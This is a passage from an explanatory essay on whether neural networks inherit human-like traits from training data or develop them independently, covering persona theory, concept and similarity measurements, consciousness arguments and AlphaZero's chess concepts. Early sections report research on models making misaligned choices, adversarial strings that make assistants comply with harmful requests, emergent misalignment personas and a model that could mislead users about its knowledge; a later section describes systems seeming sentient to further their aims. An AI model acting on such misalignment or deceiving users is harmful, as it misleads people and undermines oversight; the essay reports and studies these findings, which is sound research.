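The effects partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the network pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had learned from stories of well-behaved AI. But the network pretrained with added stories of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so behaviour after post-training does not always follow the examples in the pretraining data.

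This comes close to the counterfactual test for inheritance, because the researchers changed what people had written and the network's behaviour changed too. But the text they removed described AI systems, not people. A network that learns from stories about treacherous robots may make treacherous choices even if every storyteller was honest, because it would have acquired people's expectations about machines rather than their character. The largest effect also came from documents that other AI models had written.

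### Complicating evidence and the limits of the model

Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of behaviour that seem to count against PSM. Assistants have made mistakes that few educated people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They can contradict themselves within a few lines, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, denied it, then confirmed it again. Meaningless strings of text can also make an assistant comply with harmful requests, though no human character would find them persuasive.

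Their explanation is that the network tries to portray a human-like character but does it badly, just as an author who is bad at arithmetic cannot write a convincing mathematician. This is plausible in each case. But if every human-like behaviour supports PSM and every other behaviour counts as a bad portrayal, no behaviour could refute it. PSM is easier to test where it predicts an unexpected result, as it might have done with the bird names.

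Some proponents of this view are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. This is often pictured as an alien monster, the "shoggoth", behind a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would mislead people even though none of its characters is dishonest.

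One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text the model writes in other voices. Researchers wrote the start of a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then had the model complete the message. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network usually gave each side about half the probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the other voices it produces.

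*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes another gap in PSM, which does not predict how coherent a persona will be after narrow training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training makes the Assistant more like a villain and also damages the network's ability to keep personas apart. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the role of other characters. If the Assistant still turned hostile, selection alone could explain the change.

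The forum essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of present and future AI. Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training could produce agents that no longer resemble any persona in the data, though they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

### What text conveys about the senses

A network trained on text can inherit only what people put into words, and the senses are a useful test of how much that includes. Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, degrees of loudness, consonants, tastes and timbres. The ratings correlated with people's for all six. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. The human data for pitch and consonants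 were new, so the models could not have memorised them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this sensory knowledge surprisingly rich for models trained largely on text.

The colour wheel is good evidence of inheritance. Physically, the colours of the spectrum form a line, with red and violet at opposite ends. People find red and violet similar because of how human vision works, and a species with different eyes would presumably describe them differently. The pitch spiral is weaker evidence, since notes an octave apart also have a simple physical relation (one has twice the frequency of the other). Neither result shows that the models have anything like the experience of colour or sound, because an accurate description of human similarity judgements would be enough to produce both.

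*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer limits. The researchers compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, none of which is a current model. Some ratings concerned general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense or through actions with each part of the body. For each property, the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for general properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

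All six successes on senses and actions came from GPT-4. It was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was largest for properties closely related to vision. Gemini had a similar but weaker advantage over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so images may not explain the whole improvement.

A network can match people closely on whether a flower is pleasant but much less closely on what it is like to handle one. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on actions. People may rarely describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. More detailed descriptions would close the gap if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

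### Instruction tuning and human-like concepts

Post-training may increase a model's resemblance to humans as well as select a persona. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open language models on 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to build a map of the model's concepts, rotated and scaled it to fit a map based on human judgements, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

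*Instruction tuning*, which is post-training on requests and suitable replies, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Its coefficient was 0.13 after the researchers controlled for other model properties, while the next-largest positive coefficient, for the width of certain layers, was 0.05. Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor in a second test with emotion words. Models trained on images as well as text did slightly worse than text-only models when other factors were equal, though the sample included few image-trained models.

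In the few model families with suitable saved versions, the fit with humans improved when the models learned from example replies and from preferences between answers. It changed little when they learned from automatic checks of whether an answer was correct. This could be inheritance, since people write many of the example replies and choose between answers, and may pass on human concepts to the network by doing so.

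Task pressure could produce the same pattern. An assistant that answers people's questions has to group things as its users do, regardless of who wrote its training examples, while training against checks on mathematics or code puts little pressure on how it groups objects such as lions and banjos. A third possibility is that tuning made the models better at taking the test but did not improve their concepts. Studdiford and colleagues built the maps from written answers, and a pretrained model that understands the objects may still fail to follow the instruction to reply with one name.

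The result for FastText makes the third explanation more plausible. FastText is an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it in ordinary text. It has had no instruction tuning and cannot answer questions, so the researchers used its numbers directly. Although FastText is far smaller than any of the language models, its map fitted the human one notably well. Ordinary text therefore contains much of the human arrangement, and instruction tuning may mainly help a model express it.

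Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after tuning would be a better test, because it would not depend on the model's ability to follow instructions. To separate inheritance from task pressure, researchers could tune copies of one model on replies from groups of people who categorise objects differently, and check whether the copies' concepts differ in the same way.

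### A model trained on alien text

A thought experiment from an internet forum is an extreme version of the counterfactual test, in which an alien civilisation trains a network like ours on its own writing. Only some of that network's representations should match those of our networks.

| What the network represents | Expected match with human representations |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic and chemistry | Close, since vinegar reacts with baking soda on any planet |
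| Obstacles, food and danger | Partial, depending on the aliens' bodies and surroundings |
| Similarity between colours | Close only if the aliens' eyes work much like ours |
| Deceit, loyalty and revenge | Possible, if the aliens also evolved in competing and cooperating groups |
| Human manners and moral judgements | Poor, since nothing in the text describes them |

One participant in the discussion expected the alien network to have more in common with our language models than our models have with us. Both kinds of network would write a long program without getting tired and begin each session with no memory of the last. Another replied that the data matter more for what a network can predict. A network trained on alien text could predict a chemical reaction but not how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. The two views can both be right, because the first is about how the networks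 operate and the second is about what they represent.

The last two rows matter most for PSM. An assistant built from the alien network would draw on alien characters, and training it to be helpful would select whatever the aliens regard as a helpful person. If the aliens had never written about anyone like a human assistant, a few thousand examples of human politeness might select a persona that is polite for very different reasons than a human would be.

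A match in the fourth row would also be hard to interpret. If the alien network and ours represented revenge in the same way, each could have inherited the idea from its own civilisation, which had developed it independently under similar conditions. The convergence would then have occurred between the two species, long before anyone trained a network.

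## The view that the resemblance is shallow or overstated

A sceptic can accept all the published similarity scores and still doubt that networks and people have much in common. Some scores may be high for reasons unrelated to what either system has learned. A network that copies human behaviour well may also show every outward sign of a human trait without having anything like the trait.

### How size inflates a similarity score

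A similarity measure should give two networks with random weights a score of zero, because neither has learned anything, but many measures don't. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić started from this puzzle. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they trace the nonzero scores to the width and depth of the networks.

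Width is the number of units in a layer. With very many units, random patterns of activity for different items all lie about equally far apart, so each item resembles only itself. Two unrelated wide networks therefore have nearly the same table of similarities, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables, gives them a high score. If each network has $d$ independent random units and the test uses $n$ items, the expected score is about

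$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items, this is 0.2 for 256 units and 0.8 for 4,096. The units of a trained network are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Neighbour overlap hardly depends on width. When each of $n$ items has $k$ neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Depth can raise similarity scores because researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers across the two and report the best match. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are alike, so there are fewer independent comparisons than pairs of layers, but the best chance score still tends to be higher for deeper networks. Larger language models tend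 to be both wider and deeper, so their raw scores could rise with size even if their representations did not become more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They leave the activity of both networks unchanged but scramble the pairing of items, so that a photograph of a wolf might go with a caption about a truck. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers, on many scrambled pairings. The 95th percentile of the resulting scores serves as a threshold $\tau$, and a raw score $s$ becomes

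$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

Suppose two small models have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two large models have a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the corrected score falls with model size even though the raw score rises.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the captioned images from the original test of the Platonic representation hypothesis. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Larger models therefore seem to match more closely in which items are neighbours, but not clearly in the overall arrangement.

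Gröger and colleagues call their conclusion the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis* and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. EPFL calls the apparent convergence misleading. Gröger and colleagues' milder description fits the data better, because a correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and the loss of a trend after correction removes evidence for global convergence but is not evidence against it.

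### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when it is combined with choosing the best layers. Suppose two networks match best in their middle layers, with a raw score of 0.70, where chance alone would give 0.30. In the last layers, activity varies in many more directions, and chance alone would give 0.65. The best score on scrambled pairings then comes from the last layers, so the correction compares the middle-layer match with 0.65 instead of 0.30. If chance scores in the last layers rise quickly with model size, growing agreement in the middle layers can disappear from the corrected scores.

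Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with vision models. A value of 1 means that every larger model scored higher.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

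The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, comparing only the middle layers or only the last ones, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families.

These results reopen the question of global convergence but do not settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed to −0.88. The results also depend on how the data are prepared. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend was 0.70 with the original study's method, which clips extreme values, and −1.00 without the clipping. Removing the clipping also changed the trend for neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92, so the one finding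 that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction can also depend on a technical choice.

Researchers also dispute whether agreement on neighbours extends to larger structures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* joined all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible links. More capable vision and language models shared more of these links, even after correction. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so most of the agreement that seems global is local.

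### Broad agreement and disagreement in detail

Agreement between models about which sentences are neighbours can increase with the models' ability and still be low. Among the 16 language models that Wu and Khosla compared, the agreement score was only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, against 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. The score rose steadily as the neighbourhoods widened, reaching 0.31 when each contained a fifth of the sentences.

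This result could hold alongside Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement was the more robust kind, although the two seem to conflict. Wu and Khosla compare nearby and distant sentences within the same pairs of models, while Gröger and colleagues examine how agreement changes as models become more capable. These invented scores are consistent with both results.

| | Nearby items | All items |
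|---|---|---|
| Less capable models | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| More capable models | 0.15 | 0.53 |

In both rows, agreement is much lower for nearby items, but it grows only for those items. The studies also differ in the models they compared, with one comparing language models with each other and the other comparing vision models with language models. Wu and Khosla's score depends on the order of the distances as well as on which items are neighbours.

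The score of 0.10 is better than it looks, because Wu and Khosla counted a pair of sentences if they were neighbours in either model. If the two models were unrelated, nearly every such pair would be close in one and at a random distance in the other, which would give a score of about −0.6 in the simplest case. However, the gap between nearby and distant sentences is not just a result of how they chose the pairs. It also appeared when they weighted each pair by its closeness in both models, which avoids this bias.

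The models agree on more than topic. Within groups of sentences that had the same meaning but different wording, the average score was 0.50, slightly higher than the 0.48 for varied sentences. The models also share a sensitivity to negation and word order. When one model received negated versions of the other's sentences, such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" for "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", the score fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the words for one model lowered it from 0.47 to 0.22. Swapping who did what to whom, however, made little difference.

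### Similar scores from different representations

Comparisons with brains have a further weakness when they use a fitted linear map to predict brain activity from network activity, because the map can amplify a network's minor features and ignore its major ones. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Models with different architectures or training goals predicted brain activity about equally well when other conditions were the same, while the choice of training images made the largest difference. Many models reached similarly high scores although their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of linking models to brains "may be too flexible".

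Measures without a fitted map can also mislead, because they give most weight to whatever varies most. *Representation Biases* reports that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones. If a network represents two unrelated properties, one simple and one complex, and its activity varies nine times as much with the simple one, its CKA score is 0.99 when compared with a network that represents only the simple property and 0.11 when compared with one that represents only the complex property. Such biases can therefore make networks look more or less alike than they are, so correcting for them would not always support the sceptical view.

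*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) looked for the properties behind similarity judgements by applying the same method to people's odd-one-out choices and to the choices implied by a vision network's activity. Most of the dimensions behind the human choices were semantic, such as whether something is an animal. The network relied mostly on visual dimensions, such as shape or colour, and on dimensions that mixed visual and semantic properties. The network's similarities among objects still correlated with people's at 0.55.

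People and the network could also make the same choice for different reasons. Given a wolf, a dog and a truck, a person might choose the truck as the odd one out because it is not an animal, and the network might choose it because it has no fur. If a fur coat replaced the truck, the person would choose the coat, but the network might not. Agreement on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that people and the network would agree when different kinds of things look alike.

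Training can narrow the gap between the representations of vision networks and those of humans. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes AligNet, a method that does this by training human semantic structure into the networks. But the networks inherit the added likeness from human data, so it is not evidence that they would develop the same structure from images alone.

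### The mimicry argument

Better measurements would not answer a second kind of sceptic, who doubts that outward likeness tells us much about what is behind it. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply this doubt to consciousness:

1. When a mimic displays a sign, the sign is not normally enough to show that the mimic has the trait that the sign indicates in the original.
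2. Many important AI systems mimic human signs of consciousness.
3. We therefore cannot infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would normally show that a person is.

The first premise depends on what counts as mimicry. For Schwitzgebel and Pober, a likeness is mimicry if it exists because of how an audience responds to it, and the audience responds that way because the copied feature indicates something in the original. For example, a designer makes a toy say "hello" because children know the word as a greeting, but the toy has no intention to greet anyone. By contrast, someone who crosses a stream by copying another person's steps imitates that person but does not mimic them, since the aim is only to keep dry. A mimic may also happen to have the trait, so the premise is only that we need further evidence.

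Schwitzgebel and Pober support the second premise by pointing to pretraining, which rewards a language model only for matching human text. The model's outputs would change if the texts were different, even in the same world, but would stay the same in a different world with the same texts. They argue that a child's language is different because a child who demands food is usually hungry.

They do not hold AI systems to a higher standard merely because people built them. If an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, they would assume that it was conscious. They would not assume the same of a robot that behaved just as well, because its designers could have copied that behaviour from us, an explanation that does not apply to the alien. In their view, a system's history affects what we may conclude about its consciousness but need not affect whether it is conscious.

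The second premise is easier to dispute than the first. Pretraining trains a model to match text regardless of whether anyone will treat its output as a sign of something, so an audience matters only in the developers' plans for the finished product. Developers also reward models for working programs and correct proofs, whether or not these resemble what a person would write. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such training makes a system less of a pure mimic, and that their argument would no longer apply to one trained mainly by interacting with the world. They maintain that current language models still owe most of their human-like output to pretraining.

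A training goal also does not determine how a system achieves it. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* notes that a system can acquire one capacity while learning to do something else. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree and give memory as an example. Faking a long-term memory could become impractical if the audience is demanding enough, since the obvious way to act reliably as if one remembers is to remember. Their argument is therefore weakest for traits defined by what they enable a system to do, such as memory or planning, and strongest for conscious experience, because nobody has shown that any particular performance requires it.

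### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raise a similar difficulty about *sentience*, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, in an essay republished by York University's news site, YFile (2023). They call it the *gaming problem*. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Scientists judge whether an animal is sentient from many *markers*, such as tending a wound, because no single test is decisive.
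2. A marker is evidence only if it is more likely in a sentient system than in one that is not.
3. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text, which shows how sentient beings behave, and their training rewards them for reproducing it.
4. Persuading people that it is sentient can help a system to achieve its objectives even if it is not.
5. A language model may therefore display the markers whether or not it is sentient, so they are no longer good evidence.

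Suppose an injured animal guards its leg with probability 0.9 if it feels pain and 0.01 if it does not. By the law of likelihood, seeing it guard its leg favours pain over no pain by a factor of 90. If a language model describes pain convincingly with probability 0.9 whether or not it feels pain, the factor is 1, and any number of such descriptions gives no evidence either way.

The fourth step strengthens the argument but is not essential, because copying human text could produce the markers even if they served no further purpose. In passages quoted by LSE (2023), Andrews and Birch warn against assuming that only a sentient system could aim to seem sentient. A program designed to keep people talking, for instance, might do so better if they believed it enjoyed their company, even if it had no intention to deceive them.

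Birch and colleagues have tried to find a test that does not depend on a model's reports about itself. According to Scientific American, they took the idea from an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks and noted how much pain made them abandon their shells. For language models, they used a game in which the option worth the most points came with a stated penalty of pain. This is better than asking a model whether it suffers, but the gaming problem remains, because people often write about giving up a reward to avoid pain and a model could have learned that pattern too.

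*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if an AI system behaved exactly like a person by every observable measure, it would be inconsistent to attribute consciousness to the person and deny it to the system. This holds only if we may consider nothing but behaviour. Two other arguments treat the person and the system differently even if they behave identically. Schwitzgebel and Pober do so because of how the behaviour came about, and Andrews and Birch because only the system learned the markers of consciousness from a record of human life.

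### What internal features add

The best reply to both arguments is to look inside the network. In experiments by Nadaf and by Vetter and colleagues, blocking or strengthening persona features changed how often models gave misaligned answers. These results count against the idea that a language model's answers come only from statistics about words. Something inside these models corresponds to a human-like trait and affects their answers to many unrelated questions.

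Every output has some internal cause, so finding the cause of a human-like output does not show that the model has the human trait. Cutting a wire would silence a toy that says "hello", but this would not show that the toy had meant to greet anyone. It matters more whether the cause plays the same role as the human trait. Fear in people directs attention to threats, interrupts other plans and makes the danger easier to remember. A feature that only made a model write "I'm afraid" would resemble the expression of fear. If it also made the model check for threats and abandon risky plans, in situations unlike any in its training data, it would resemble fear itself much more closely.

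A feature can also affect behaviour because it represents a trait in somebody else. A novelist's idea of fear influences what a frightened character does, but the novelist may be calm. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for inner conflict responded to fictional dilemmas as well as the model's own. Strengthening such a feature might give the network the trait, or it might only lead the network to portray a character who has it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the feature also affects tasks in which the model is not playing a character.

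Even if a feature in a neural network did everything fear does in people, the question of consciousness would remain open, because there is no agreed theory of which internal processes produce experience. The feature also would not show where the resemblance came from, since the network could have learned it from human text or developed it independently. Finding such a feature in a network that had never learned from human data would at least rule out copying.

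## Whether human-like features appear without human data

The most direct test of convergence is to train a network without human data and look for human-like features in it. If a feature appears, the network did not copy it from people. The absence of a feature is harder to interpret. A network trained only on satellite images has no opportunity to learn about faces, so its lack of face features does not show that other networks copied theirs from people.

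People design every network, choose its data and decide which results to publish. The question in each case is whether these choices could have produced the human-like feature.

### Edge detectors from sparse coding

The oldest example comes from the first stage of vision in the cortex. Many cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, called *simple cells*, respond best to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and width. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested whether such cells might be an efficient way to describe natural scenes. Their program described each small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a sum of patterns $\varphi_i$ in amounts $a_i$, and adjusted both to reduce

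$$E = \sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\varphi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate description of the patch. The second penalises the use of many patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. One possible penalty is the size of each amount, $S(a)=|a|$. The amounts (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is 2 for the first set and 4 for the second, so it favours using one pattern strongly over using four weakly. This method is called *sparse coding*, and the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to find features in language models apply the same principle.

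The patterns started out random. After training on photographs of natural landscapes, most of them had become short edges at various places, angles and scales, much like the stimuli that simple cells prefer. Natural scenes are full of contours, so one edge pattern can account for many pixels. The sparseness penalty also mattered, because principal component analysis, which looks for the patterns that capture the most variation without requiring sparseness, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch and look little like what simple cells prefer.

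People took the photographs, but their choice of subjects can hardly explain the edges, since tree trunks and rocks have edges anyway. The choice of penalty is a more serious concern, because Olshausen and Field knew what simple cells respond to and were looking for a principle that would explain those responses. Still, the penalty contains no term for edges, angles or positions. Edge detectors are therefore a strong case of convergence, though on a feature of mammalian vision in general rather than of human vision specifically.

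### Vision learned from satellites and microscopes

Edges are a small part of what people see. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, tested how much more of human vision a network can develop from images unlike those people normally see. DINOv3 suits this test because it is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers trained three copies of a model with 300 million weights from scratch, each on 10 million images of one kind:

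- **Everyday images** came from the web, street views and ImageNet. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, the first version of the study, also mentions public Instagram posts.
- **Satellite images** showed the ground from above, with each pixel covering 0.6 metres.
- **Cell images** were fluorescence microscope pictures of structures such as the nucleus and mitochondria.

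All three models had the same design, number of images and length of training. The researchers compared the models with two sets of brain recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs, came from eight people who had each viewed 10,000 natural scenes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when it occurs, came from four people who had viewed 22,500 photographs of objects.

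Training made all three models more brain-like, raising their encoding, spatial and temporal scores. By the end of training, the model trained on everyday images scored significantly higher than the other two on all three measures. Its advantage appeared in every brain region studied, from the primary visual cortex to Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex.

The encoding scores in this study are low in absolute terms. For the largest DINOv3 model, trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, the average correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI activity across the brain locations analysed rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The highest correlation at any location was 0.45. So although the satellite and cell models became more like the brain, they remained far from a full account of human vision.

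Raugel and colleagues conclude that statistics shared by very different kinds of images are enough for early visual representations to start developing. Since satellite and microscope images don't show what interests people in daily life, this part of the resemblance is probably convergent. The advantage of everyday images is harder to interpret, because people chose what to photograph, but the pictures also show solid objects from ground level, as human eyes see them. A fourth model trained on images from unattended street cameras would help separate the effect of human selection from that of a shared viewpoint.

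The brain recordings also favoured the everyday model, because people had viewed only everyday scenes and objects. The other two models had not been trained on such images, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. Raugel and colleagues suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of images. They also could not tell whether the everyday model's advantage came from simple properties, such as colour and texture, or from the meaning of the scenes. Its advantage in the primary visual cortex suggests that simple properties account for at least some of it.

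Another limit is that DINOv3 processes images in a hierarchy of layers by design, which may help it match the brain's hierarchy. The researchers found similar effects of training in seven other vision models, but compared image types only in DINOv3. The brain recordings were also coarse, came from adults, and mostly captured passive viewing.

### Newborn chicks and networks in the same world

Even the everyday model had a very different visual history from the people in the scanner, but newborn animals allow a closer match. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day, need no parental care and can live in a strictly controlled environment from hatching. Justin Wood and colleagues at Indiana University raise each chick in a chamber where it sees only one object, a virtual one on a screen. Chicks *imprint*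 on such an object, staying close to it as they would to their mother, so researchers can test recognition by showing the object from a new angle beside an unfamiliar one.

Chicks can recognise an object from new angles after seeing it from only a limited range of viewpoints, but their success depends on what they have seen. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects, even when a drawing turned through a full 360°.

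Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave networks nearly the same visual experience as the chicks. They rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated chick saw as it moved around, and trained several kinds of network on those images. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. Those that learned by treating images close together in time as related also succeeded and failed on many of the same viewpoints as the chicks. The training used no human photographs, labels or words, so the networks and chicks converged on the skill and partly on its pattern of errors.

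However, the same surroundings do not always produce the same result. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) placed artificial agents in a virtual chamber with four white walls and one object, and let them choose their own movements. The agents learned by reinforcement, with a built-in drive to explore instead of an external reward. Although they all had the same architecture and surroundings, only some imprinted on the object. The study concludes that the agents lacked the learning mechanisms that steer chicks towards useful behaviour.

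Evolution gave chicks those mechanisms, while researchers chose the networks' learning rules, and the time-based networks did well partly because their rule was useful. The comparison between networks and chicks supports convergence on a basic skill that chicks and people share, but it does not show that either chicks or networks represent objects as people do.

### Chess concepts learned by self-play

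Chess allows a test of more abstract concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game without any human games to study. Its network takes a position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search program uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero began with random weights and played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. With search, it plays better than any human.

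In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose human-written scoring formula rates things such as king safety and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

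They trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activity of each layer, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on other positions. They also tried to predict each concept directly from the network's input, because some concepts, such as the number of pawns, are easy to read off the board. If a layer gives better predictions than the input, the network has computed something relevant to the concept.

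Many concepts passed this test. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onward. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues also tested how the concepts related to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, $v$. They fitted the formula

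$$v \approx \tanh\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big),$$

where $c_j$ is the value of a concept and the weight $w_j$ measures its contribution. The function tanh keeps the estimate between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When the concepts were the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn from books. In a second version with broader concepts, the total value of the pieces became important first. King safety, threats and mobility followed at around 32,000 steps.

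As with any probe, these results do not show that the network uses the concepts, and a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. The probes could find only the concepts they were trained to detect, and some of those, mostly about pawns, were hard to detect. The largest errors included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The ratings differed because Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its scoring formula does not need to include them, while AlphaZero searches differently and its network has to predict more.

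Human concepts also became harder to detect in some later layers. After about 100,000 training steps, the later layers predicted Stockfish's assessment of an imbalance in pieces less accurately than earlier layers did. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. This suggests that a network can compute human concepts as an intermediate step towards less familiar representations, although the study did not test learning without human data.

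### Different routes to similar chess

If chess alone determined how a player develops, AlphaZero's training should resemble the history of human play. McGrath and colleagues compared the variety of first moves in the two, measured in bits. The variety is 0 bits if White always opens with the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally common.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.33 (1400–1800) | 1.87 (end of the 20th century) |
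| AlphaZero | 4.32 (before training) | 2.76–3.02 (after a million steps, three runs) |

Human chess players at first favoured one opening move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and gradually accepted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with every move equally likely and then dropped the bad ones. This difference is partly due to how its designers started the training.

Four training runs also differed in their replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two chose a traditional pawn move 86–89% of the time. The other two chose the Berlin defence, which human players long considered slightly inferior, 89–93% of the time. The two replies are about equally good, so self-play converged on strong moves, but chance determined which one a run preferred. If a network trained only on human games, such as Maia, shared a human preference between equally good moves, that would be better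 evidence of inheritance than if it valued a queen above a knight.

AlphaZero also has concepts that are not part of ordinary human play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for them without specifying them in advance. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the continuations AlphaZero preferred from worse ones, and kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, and as novel if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

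Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted fresh positions. All four improved. With so few players, some of the gain might have come from practice on unusual positions, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. It does not show how many they can learn, because Schut and colleagues had already removed the concepts that another network could not learn.

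### Grid cells as a warning

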